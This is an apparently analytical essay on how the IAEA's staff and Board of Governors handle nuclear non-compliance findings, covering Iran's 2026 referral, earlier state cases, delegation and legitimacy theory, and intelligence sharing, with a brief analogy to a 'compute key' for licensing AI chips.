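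Iran, Russia and China rejected the referral in a joint statement, saying that it "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, argued on state television that there was nothing to refer, because Iran had not been non-compliant and what the Board called violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible".

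Baghaei's argument does not hold against the Board's original verdict, which came the day before the first attack and concerned uranium traces that Iran had not explained since 2019. The argument is stronger for the bombed sites, because inspectors cannot safely enter buildings under bombardment. The IAEA itself accepted in November 2025 that the attacks had created a situation that required both sides to cooperate. One of the states proposing the referral had also bombed those sites, which made it easier for Iran to present the vote as political.

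But Iran could perform some of its duties without letting anyone into a damaged building. Its safeguards agreement requires it to report on the affected facilities and the material in them, and it had not done so. According to the four sponsors, the agency has also said repeatedly that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

The IAEA Statute leaves it to governments to decide whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to refer it to the Security Council, so the complaint that this politicises a technical matter misdescribes the system. Russia and China both sit on the Board, and both voted to refer Iran in 2006.

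### What the referral of 2026 produced

Eight days after the vote, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate of the Security Council's expert panel on Iran, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, and Grossi urged Iran to grant access without further delay. Russia disputed the meeting's legality. Diplomats had expected little from the referral, which Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

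Russia and China cannot veto a Council meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. When they objected to an earlier meeting on Iran, in June 2026, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*. Liberia's representative warned then against letting "procedural disagreement" become "a substitute for action".

The Board discussed Iran again in November 2026. Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but that it was committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Grossi told the Board that inspectors had worked only at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to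 let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

Iran did face UN sanctions by then, but they had not come through the Board. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal included a procedure known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the suspension, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China reject this step as illegal.

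Snapback worked because it brought sanctions back if the Security Council deadlocked, whereas a deadlock normally means no sanctions. A referral by the Board leaves the normal rule in place.

### North Korea, Libya and Syria

The Board referred North Korea to the UN Security Council less than two months after it refused an inspection. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but inspectors found signs in samples from its reprocessing plant that it had done so several times. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold the waste, and North Korea refused. On 25 February, after seeing American satellite images of the sites, the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea instead announced that it would leave the NPT.

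On 1 April the Board found non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. It relied on paragraph 19, stating that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and did not claim to know where any missing plutonium was. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and the Board reported it to the Council again. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

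The Libyan case was easier because Libya had already agreed to disarm. After secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced in December 2003 that it would end its nuclear weapons programme, for which it had bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents. ElBaradei reported on the undeclared work in February 2004. In March the Board found Libya in non-compliance without a vote and praised its cooperation. The Board met its duty to report the case to the Security Council, but did so "for information purposes only", without asking the Council to act. The Council welcomed Libya's decision and took no measures against it.

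The Syrian case took much longer. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir al-Zour that it later said was a nearly finished reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused them further access. Unlike in North Korea, the Secretariat never asked for a special inspection, but in May 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

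Sixteen days later, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council. If abstentions had counted toward the total, the resolution would have needed 18 of 34 votes and failed by one. The Security Council discussed the case that July but took no action.

The case ended because Syria's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities cooperated, and the agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, most of it in fuel rods, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). On 9 September 2026, the day it referred Iran, the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. The staff still described the bombed building as "very likely" a reactor, but *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement at the same session, said that "we now know" that Assad's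 government had built one.

### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then confirmed that South Korean scientists had also separated plutonium in 1982. The amounts were tiny, about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium. But some of the uranium had reached 77 per cent enrichment, and South Korea had declared neither experiment.

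ElBaradei called the matter a "serious concern". The Board agreed in November 2004, but it noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board's chair issued these conclusions as a summary, so no government had to vote.

Egypt's case came three months later, in February 2005, when ElBaradei reported that Egyptian scientists had for many years converted uranium and irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium without declaring the work. The Board again expressed concern through its chair and adopted no resolution. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas research centre near Cairo, but that did not lead to a verdict either.

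### One standard, applied unevenly?

A critic would say that the Board excuses its members' friends from its legal test. South Korea is an ally of the United States, and Egypt is both an American partner and a leading non-aligned state. Iran, Syria and North Korea had few friends on the Board to protect them. The Board's defenders would say that the Statute gives the verdict to governments so that they can weigh seriousness, intent and cooperation, and that these differed widely from case to case.

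The difference in scale supports the defenders. The agency estimates that a state needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium to make a weapon, and South Korea's 0.7 grams is less than a ten-thousandth of that. Syria had built most of a reactor, and Libya had bought equipment for an entire enrichment programme. Under Carlson's proposed test, based on whether the material fits a plausible route to a bomb, the Board could reasonably treat South Korea more gently than Libya.

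The Board's treatment of Romania is harder to explain. Romania's communist government had separated about 0.1 grams of plutonium, a seventh of South Korea's amount, and its new government disclosed this voluntarily and invited inspectors. The Board still reported Romania to the Security Council for information, but did not report South Korea. One difference is that Romania's new leaders had no reason to protect the reputation of the old ones, whereas a report on South Korea would have embarrassed a sitting government.

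Cooperation does not explain the pattern either. Libya cooperated as fully as any state has, and the Board still found it non-compliant. The finding did Libya very little harm because the Board reported the case for information only. The Board could have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way, recording the breaches without asking for any penalty.

Iran provides the cleanest test, because the Board reached different verdicts on the same evidence. In 2003 it had ElBaradei's account of Iran's breaches and did not call them non-compliance. In 2005 it did, based on the same account. By then, Iran's behaviour and the state of its talks with the Europeans had changed. Those changes are sound reasons for choosing when to penalise Iran, but they have no bearing on whether it had breached its agreement before November 2003.

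There are too few cases to prove favouritism, and the states that cooperated least also tended to have the fewest allies and the most serious breaches, which makes the effects of these factors hard to separate. The record best fits a Board that uses discretion without a stated standard. Most of its individual choices are defensible, particularly its gentler handling of small and abandoned experiments. The weakness is that the Board decides whether a breach happened and what to do about it in a single step, so a government that wants to avoid a penalty also has to avoid a finding of breach. Because the Board gave no detailed reasons in the cases of South Korea and Egypt, a state like Iran can allege a double standard, and nobody can point to a rule that refutes it.

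### When nobody acts on a finding

A staff finding remains valid even if the Board ignores it. The Board used ElBaradei's 2003 report as the whole factual basis for a verdict 22 months later. The Syrian government denied the agency's judgement on its reactor, but the judgement still stood when that government fell, and evidence that emerged after 2024 supported it. A majority can return to a finding years later, so staff have good reason to report what they find even if the Board seems unlikely to act.

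Until then the finding changes nothing on the ground, and inspectors still cannot enter sites that are closed to them. In Iran, the staff began with a precise inventory of the uranium, but by the time of the referral they could not say how much had survived or where all of it was. The bombing and Iran's refusal of access caused that loss, not the Board's delay. But the Board took 454 days after its own verdict to use the strongest measure in its power.

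Prompt referrals have not reliably worked better than delayed ones. The Board referred North Korea 51 days after Blix asked for the special inspection, and North Korea still built a bomb. It referred Syria in the same resolution that found the country in noncompliance, then waited fifteen years. The referral with the largest effect was Iran's in 2006, which the Board had delayed until Russia and China supported it. Consequences have depended much more on agreement among the most powerful states than on how quickly the Board moved or how strong the staff's evidence was.

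The holder of a compute key could not put off a decision as the IAEA's Board did. If licences lasted a week, 64 would have expired in the 454 days between the verdict on Iran and its referral. Each time, the chips would have stopped unless someone signed a new licence, so deferring would have had the same effect as refusing. A board that wanted to give a laboratory more time, as the IAEA's Board wanted to give Iran, would have had to sign every week.

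## Why give findings to staff and decisions to states?

The argument for having staff make findings and states make decisions, as the IAEA does, rests on three claims. Staff know more than most governments and have less at stake, so other people believe their findings. Governments bear the consequences of a decision and have to enforce it, so only they have the right to make it. Establishing facts and deciding what to do about them are different enough that separate bodies can do them.

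The split makes sense only if all of these claims are true. If staff were no more believable than governments, states could rely on their own intelligence services. If governments had no special right to decide, staff could make the decisions too. And if nobody can keep the two tasks apart, whoever writes the finding also makes part of the decision.

### Why states hire a neutral staff

Delegation theory, which political scientists adapted from the economics of firms, explains why governments hand work to staff they do not fully control. Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney applied it to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). The member states are the "principals" and the staff are their "agent". The principals give the agent conditional authority to act for them and can take it back. They delegate when they value the agent's work more than the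 control they lose.

One benefit of giving findings to staff is shared expertise. It is cheaper for nearly 180 IAEA members to share one inspectorate than for each to train its own, and many could never afford satellites or a specialist laboratory.

Findings are also more credible when they come from staff. If the United States announces that a rival is hiding uranium, other governments have to ask whether the evidence is good or whether Washington just wants sanctions. An inspector with no rival to hurt raises less doubt. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials said that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, while IAEA inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of this and turned out to be right.

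An agent may do less than its principals want or pursue its own aims, a risk that delegation theorists call agency slack. Principals can limit it by writing detailed rules, demanding reports, choosing their agents carefully and threatening to cut budgets. The IAEA's members do all of this. For example, INFCIRC/153 caps inspection time, and the Board appoints the Director General.

Each control has a drawback, because a staff that governments control tightly is no more believable than the governments themselves. If inspectors had to clear every report with the Board, they would have little room to depart from its wishes, but their findings would not be independent. As a compromise, the Statute lets the Board direct the staff collectively but bars individual governments from giving them instructions.

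### What the staff might want

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), object that delegation theory cannot explain why a staff would have aims of its own. A lawyer or doctor would be in business without any particular client, so it is easy to see how their interests could differ from the client's. An international staff exists only because states created it and wrote its mission. Barnett and Finnemore also dispute some scholars' assumption that officials simply want bigger budgets and wider responsibilities, on the grounds that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations.

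Barnett and Finnemore's own explanation draws on the German sociologist Max Weber. People accept a bureaucracy's authority because it follows impersonal rules and has specialised knowledge. This gives staff power that does not come from the member states. Officials at the UN's refugee agency strongly influence who counts as a refugee, and so who gets protection. Staff who share information with every member narrow the gap in knowledge between rich and poor states, but they also open a new one between the states and themselves. Barnett and Finnemore argue that staff are powerful because they appear neutral and seem only to serve others.

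The same features can make a staff rigid. Officials may go on applying a rule after it has stopped serving its purpose, and specialists with the same training may overlook the same things. Barnett and Finnemore call it "pathology" when an organisation's internal culture leads it to undermine its stated goals. Their evidence comes from case studies and examples, largely of UN bodies and the World Bank, and they do not claim that these habits always appear. This is a good reason not to assume that a staff is neutral, but it does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

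The IAEA has had such habits. Its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms described diversion as the removal of declared nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson thinks this was too narrow and attributes it to the agency's focus at the time on individual facilities. Taken literally, the description excluded material that a state had never declared. The agency had already taken a broader view in Iraq in 1991 and in North Korea in 1993, but it still put the older one in the glossary.

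Staff also have institutional interests. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, points out that a referral brings the agency more demands for reports and inspections, often without more money. A Director General therefore has a reason to keep a case in Vienna. But by 2015 the staff had detected only one major case on their own, North Korea's, and playing down evidence of another would be risky.

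These interests are weaker than those of a government accusing its rival, so staff findings deserve more trust than the government's claims. Staff findings deserve the most trust when outsiders can check them. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, wants the agency to publish its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which describes problems with inspections. When he wrote, only member states received it.

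### Why governments claim the decision

Governments, unlike the IAEA's staff, can impose sanctions, cut off fuel supplies or send troops. They also suffer if the accused state retaliates. The practical argument for leaving decisions to them is that nobody should make a decision that they cannot carry out and whose consequences they will not bear.

Decisions about non-compliance can have serious consequences. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) cites reports that Israel timed its strikes on Iran to follow the Board's verdict and used it to justify war.

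But most Board members neither enforce a referral nor pay much for it, and Togo has the same vote as the United States. If states earned the right to decide by bearing the costs, those that bear most of them would have more votes or a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that draws partly on conversations with language models, shows that such arrangements are common elsewhere. The strictest voting rules usually apply to money, security and changes to an organisation's founding texts, and security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity.

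The IAEA's Board decides on non-compliance by a simple majority and leaves enforcement to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. The practical argument therefore supports the Council's role better than the Board's.

The argument also depends on enforcement being hard, but it would not be hard for the holder of a compute key. Governments might still have the better claim to the key, but that claim would have to rest on their right to decide or on the consequences they would face.

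### Whom does a board of governments represent?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Having the right means that its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them. For example, a member of a chess club has a content-independent reason to follow its rules because she agreed to, whether or not she thinks a particular rule is sensible.

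The simplest theory is that an international body is legitimate if states agreed to create it by treaty. The IAEA easily meets this condition. Buchanan and Keohane reject the theory because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such governments lack legitimacy themselves, so they cannot pass it on to an international body. China has a designated seat on the IAEA Board and Saudi Arabia an elected one, but neither country's people can vote their government out, so their governors represent whoever controls the state.

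One defense of the theory is that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that it would also give tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states are usually the majority in international bodies, and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies.

The consent of democratic states counts for more, and Buchanan and Keohane would normally require it, but they do not think it is enough. A poor democracy may join an organisation because staying out would be ruinous, so its consent is hardly free. Citizens are also far removed from the final decision. Portuguese voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, whose foreign ministry instructs a governor, who votes on a report by officials the voters have never heard of. People outside Portugal, such as an Iranian whose country faces sanctions, have no say in how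 it votes.

Some states that accept IAEA safeguards do not belong to the agency, so they cannot vote for Board members or sit on the Board. One obvious remedy, a world democracy in which everyone has an equal say, is out of reach because no worldwide political community or institutions exist to support it.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a different standard for legitimacy. An institution should not persistently violate basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and should have integrity, meaning that its conduct does not depart badly from its own procedures and goals. The more fully it meets these conditions, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It must also publicly justify its most controversial decisions and give outsiders the information they need to judge it.

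The IAEA does well on benefit, since there is no comparable worldwide nuclear inspectorate. It does less well on integrity and justification. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The IAEA's Board treated South Korea and Egypt leniently and gave few reasons, which raises a similar suspicion.

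None of these conditions requires governments to make the decision. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their results, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. On that view, an expert body that made better decisions than a board of states could have some right to make them.

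The best reply is that staff are even less accountable to voters than governors are. Portugal's parliament can question a minister about how the country voted in Vienna, but it cannot question an IAEA inspector. Only the democracies on the Board have this advantage, though. A body with members such as China and Saudi Arabia has to earn much of its legitimacy by explaining its decisions and treating similar cases the same way.

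### What surveys show

Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the sociological sense. Forethought summarises a survey in which people who work at international organisations rated those with autonomous secretariats as better at solving problems and those that decide by consensus as worse. Higher ratings for legitimacy went with regional rather than global membership, access for groups other than states, and a diplomatic culture of deliberation, but not with an autonomous secretariat.

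This pattern fits the split quite well, because it suggests that independent staff help an organisation work but do not by themselves make people accept its authority. The evidence is weak, though, because Forethought lists the direction of each link but not its size, and people who work at international organisations may overrate the value of independent staff.

The public seems to value both expertise and participation. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries, giving respondents different descriptions of how international organisations work. Democratic, technocratic and fair features all increased people's belief in an organisation's legitimacy, though fewer of these features mattered for security organisations than for economic ones. Neither this experiment nor the survey of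 officials asked people to choose between a body run by experts and one run by states, so they do not settle who should hold a power such as a compute key.

### Is non-compliance a fact?

The hardest claim to defend is that two bodies can do the two tasks separately. Suppose an inspector finds 3 kilograms of uranium metal in a laboratory storeroom, and the state's records do not mention it. The weight is a measurement that anyone with a good scale could repeat. The failure to declare the metal is a simple legal matter, because the state promised to declare all its nuclear material.

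The inspector would find it harder to decide whether this amounts to "non-compliance", which Carlson defines as a failure serious enough to undermine the agreement. That is still a legal judgement, but a lawyer cannot make it without a view on how dangerous 3 kilograms of undeclared uranium are. The Board's decision on whether to declare non-compliance this month, while the state is negotiating, is political.

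Findlay lists five features that Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, found in the cases the Board had reported to the Security Council. The undeclared activities were related to producing material for weapons, and nuclear material had escaped safeguards. Inspectors had also reported evidence that the state had a policy of concealment, that it had acted deliberately, and that it might want the capacity to build a weapon. The last three concern what a government knew or intended, which inspectors can only infer.

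Findlay also says that, whatever the evidence, governments ask openly or privately whether the accused state is an ally, whether other issues in the relationship matter more, and whether the Security Council would act. Governments should clearly answer these questions and leave weighing the metal to staff. The dispute is over who should make the legal judgement that comes between these two tasks, since either body could.

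### How much evidence is enough?

The staff also have to decide how much evidence to require before they reach any legal judgement. Suppose the error in a plutonium plant's measurements follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and inspectors raise an alarm if the measured gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The table shows how often they would be wrong.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing | Chance of no alarm when 3 kg is missing |
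|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 kg | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 kg | 0.1% | 50% |

With the lowest threshold, inspectors would wrongly suspect about seven honest plants in every hundred. With the highest, they would almost never suspect an honest plant but would overlook half of all 3-kilogram thefts. Which is better depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent state compared with overlooking a guilty one, and that can't be settled by statistics. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

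Suppose the probability that a state has diverted material is *p*, the harm of accusing it wrongly is *A* and the harm of missing a real diversion is *M*. Accusing the state does less expected harm than staying silent if *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*). The usual balance-of-probabilities standard sets this threshold at 50 per cent, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a diversion is nine times as bad as a wrong accusation, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

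The IAEA already has numerical thresholds. Its staff call a mismatch between a facility's records and what inspectors observe a "discrepancy". If the discrepancy involves at least one "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, they call it an "anomaly", which is more serious. The agency defined these quantities in the late 1970s, and the Board agreed to them on a "provisional basis". According to Findlay, they were still in force in 2015, although some observers considered them too high. The staff describe the quantities as a guide for planning inspections, not as rigid limits, but the quantities still influence which problems the Board hears about.

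One answer to Rudner is that staff can report probabilities and leave the threshold to governments. If inspectors told the Board there was a 30 per cent chance of diversion, each government could decide whether that was enough. This works best when measurement error is the only uncertainty. It is much harder when staff have to combine satellite photographs, a state's refusal to allow access and secret information from foreign intelligence agencies. They have to decide which sources are credible enough to use, so they apply a threshold before they reach any probability.

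Early in the Iraq case, the Secretariat sent the Security Council a report that cited evidence but did not assess whether Iraq was complying. Findlay writes that this quickly proved inadequate, and the staff never did it again. Governments wanted the people who understood the evidence to explain what it meant. The staff later interpreted evidence for the Board again when they called Syria's bombed building "very likely" a reactor. Former American and IAEA officials considered it new for the Board to act on such an assessment without definitive proof.

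### When the board cannot check the report

Because the Board needs the staff's interpretation, it has less control than its legal powers suggest. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a boss with formal authority and a subordinate who may know more.

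The boss and the subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would be disastrous, so anyone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than choose at random. With probability *E*, the boss learns which project is best, and with probability *e*, the subordinate does. If the boss knows, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate knows, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases.

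Suppose a board has all the formal authority but can check the facts for itself in only 20 per cent of cases, while its staff learn them in 90 per cent. The staff's view then determines the outcome in the 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9) where only they know the facts. The board acts on its own knowledge in 20 per cent, and in the remaining 8 per cent nobody knows enough to act.

A board could regain control by investigating more itself, but Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate has less reason to work hard when the boss is more likely to know the answer, because the subordinate's effort matters only when the boss remains uninformed. If the boss's chance of knowing the answer rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the subordinate's discoveries decide the matter in at most 30 per cent of cases instead of 80 per cent. A board that rechecked every report could therefore end up with worse reports.

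The model fits the IAEA only roughly. Inspectors present an account of the facts rather than a project they want to pursue, and the Board is a group of states rather than a single boss. The United States has satellites and a large intelligence service, while Findlay notes that some small delegations have no technical advisers in Vienna or at home. Rauf (2024), a former IAEA official, writes in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* that most governors come from foreign ministries.

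If only five of the 35 members could check a report for themselves, a majority of the full Board would still need at least 13 members who relied on somebody else's account, such as the staff's or a powerful ally's. Members' real authority is therefore very unequal, even though their votes are equal.

The Director General's wording is some evidence of the staff's influence. Findlay compared the terms in the Director General's reports with the Board's response.

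| State | Director General's term | Did the Board find non-compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Romania | Non-compliance (in an oral report) | Yes |
| North Korea | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Iran, 2003 onwards | Breach | Yes, in 2005 |
| Libya | Breach | Yes |
| South Korea | Failures to report; serious concern | No |
| Egypt | Repeated failures; matter of concern | No |
| Syria | No such term | Yes |

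In every case except Syria's, the Board found non-compliance when the Director General had used "non-compliance" or "breach", and did not when the language was milder. With South Korea and Egypt, the Board adopted the Director General's terms. This may not mean that the Board was following the staff. The breaches differed in seriousness, and Findlay observes that staff try to learn how far the Board is likely to go before choosing their wording.

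The Board also relies on staff findings at the end of a case. In 2008 the United States worried that Director General ElBaradei might declare on his own that Iran was back in compliance, so it arranged for the Board to adopt a resolution on Libya to establish that only the Board could make such a declaration. But the Board had no independent knowledge of whether Libya had corrected its violations, and relied on ElBaradei's conclusion that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage".

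Staff lawyers have also helped define the Board's powers. In November 2003 the IAEA's legal counsel concluded that the Board could act without a formal determination of non-compliance and could choose whether to refer a state to the Security Council. Findlay writes that this conclusion never reached the Board. The governments that sponsored Iran's referral in 2026 contradicted it, claiming that the Board had a duty to report.

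### Should the staff say "non-compliance"?

Until 2003 staff generally assumed that a Director General who reported a serious breach had to call it non-compliance. The word became politically explosive during the first Iranian case, and the Secretariat took legal advice that it did not have to use the word, which it has avoided since.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argues that the change did harm. He considers the difference between a "breach of its obligation to comply" and "non-compliance" to be "a distinction without a difference". But Iran used it to argue, after its first referral, that the referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any non-compliance.

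Goldschmidt wants the Board to announce that any report by the Director General on an individual state's safeguards counts as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General states otherwise in it. The annual report on all states would be exempt. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding if it thought the circumstances did not warrant one. This would leave the legal judgement to the staff and the political choice to governments. A Board that wanted to spare a state would have to do so openly, without implying that no breach had occurred.

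Findlay supports the current practice and thinks Goldschmidt's rule would make a flexible process too automatic. A Director General may have strong suspicions but not enough evidence for an accusation, and a verdict that the Board rejected would damage the agency. A state may also be more willing to cooperate before anyone labels it a violator. If the Director General declared a violation, governments would come under pressure to agree and to refer the state to the Security Council. In Findlay's view, the staff protect their reputation for being neutral and technical by reporting the facts and their suspicions and leaving the verdict to the Board.

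Alvira also wants to keep the staff's technical work separate from the Board's politics, and warns that people can mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme. That is a good reason to be careful with the term "non-compliance", but the risk exists whether the staff or the Board uses it, and the finding that preceded Israel's strikes came from the Board.

Avoiding the word has not protected the staff's reputation as much as Findlay hoped. Iran accused the Director General of "partiality" in 2025, and an accused state will probably object to a damaging report however it is worded. Findlay's concern about a public disagreement between staff and Board is a stronger reason to avoid the word. If the staff declared a state non-compliant and the Board voted the other way, the state could quote the Board against the inspectors for years.

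In 2009, an international commission on nuclear disarmament recommended that the IAEA confine itself essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Findlay rejects this, arguing that the Board is the proper place for political judgements and that its delegations know more about safeguards than their colleagues in New York. The recommendation would also give the final word to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

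Goldschmidt and Findlay disagree less about facts than about how to treat a report that doesn't use the word "non-compliance". At present, such a report leaves the Board free to say that nobody has found non-compliance. Goldschmidt's rule would remove that excuse. Findlay objects that a Director General could get around the rule by stating that the report was not one of non-compliance, which would restore the present situation. But the Director General would have to sign that statement, and any government on the Board could ask what evidence supported it.

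## How can each body be captured?

A rule about the Director General's wording, such as Goldschmidt's, helps little if the Director General or the staff already favour one side. Governments seldom need bribes to win that favour, because inspectors depend on them for secret information and specialists, and the head of an agency depends on them for the job. Board members, by contrast, openly act for their own governments, so a board is captured when a few members control the rest or when members sell their votes.

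### Secret information from governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. The agency began searching for undeclared activities as well as checking declared ones, and came to rely more on outside information, as Hibbs describes in *Intel Inside* (2012). Most of this information is public, but some comes from national intelligence agencies.

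Secret information is hard to check. A government that hands over a photograph usually degrades it first, which makes it harder to authenticate. Former IAEA official Tariq Rauf explains in Gevorgyan's interview *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026) that the government often also insists on anonymity and forbids the agency to show the material to the accused state, which must then answer a charge without seeing the evidence.

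Few people at the agency see this material. According to an assessment by Rauf and Robert Kelley, another former official, quoted in Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a government usually gives documents to an assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, or briefs them at its embassy. The agency has no set procedure for sharing the material with the Board or the accused state. Russia's governor complained in 2014 that this left member states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He wanted the staff to disclose the source of any outside information and defend it before the Board.

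Two Directors General reached opposite conclusions about such material. In 2003 ElBaradei rightly rejected intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. In November 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, published intelligence about past Iranian weapons work that he judged to be authentic. Jenkins, the former British governor, writes that its publication persuaded European governments to adopt harsh sanctions. He says there is no proof that anyone fabricated the material, but he thinks the suspicion is reasonable because some of Iran's opponents were willing to sabotage its centrifuges and had a motive to invent evidence.

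If the agency refused all secret information, it would miss much of what states hide. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verification, even though it creates risks for both inspectors and spies. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, provide some evidence for this view. They collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency gained wider inspection rights in the same era, so better secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

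Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence. Governments share evidence because the agency keeps it secret, but that secrecy also prevents the accused from rebutting it. If the agency disclosed every source, as Russia's governor proposed, it would probably receive much less evidence.

### Choosing what to investigate

Governments also influence a secretariat's staff by choosing which secrets to share with them. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules by revealing how common cheating is and making each cheat look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively.

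Suppose two states each hide an enrichment plant, and a major power with good satellites is hostile to one and allied with the other. It sends the IAEA photographs of its enemy's plant only. The inspectors visit, measure honestly and report a violation. Their report is accurate, but the agency has recorded only one of the two offenders. Nobody could detect this bias by checking the report, because it comes from the lack of a report on the ally's plant.

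Governments also control when they share information. The United States briefed the IAEA on Syria's reactor at Deir al-Zour in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed it, so inspectors never had a chance to see the building intact.

The staff can protect themselves by planning their own searches the same way for every country. The IAEA does this through "diversion path analysis": it works out the steps a state would need to take to make a weapon and looks for signs of each. But even a uniform method can look partial. Rauf says that much of the momentum for the agency's current approach came from the United States, including from its nuclear weapons laboratories, which paid for some of the work. Russian diplomats began calling the approach "intelligence-driven".

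### Officials on loan: the UN inspectors in Iraq

The best-documented abuse of an international inspectorate took place in Iraq. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM answered to the Council, not to the Secretary-General, and governments lent it many of its inspectors.

Iraq hid its weapons with the help of the security forces that guarded its president, Saddam Hussein. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry radio scanners to record those forces' coded messages. A *Washington Post* article of January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes what followed. At first, analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that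 sent the messages to its National Security Agency. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the Americans gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only what they judged relevant, so UNSCOM had no way of knowing what was missing.

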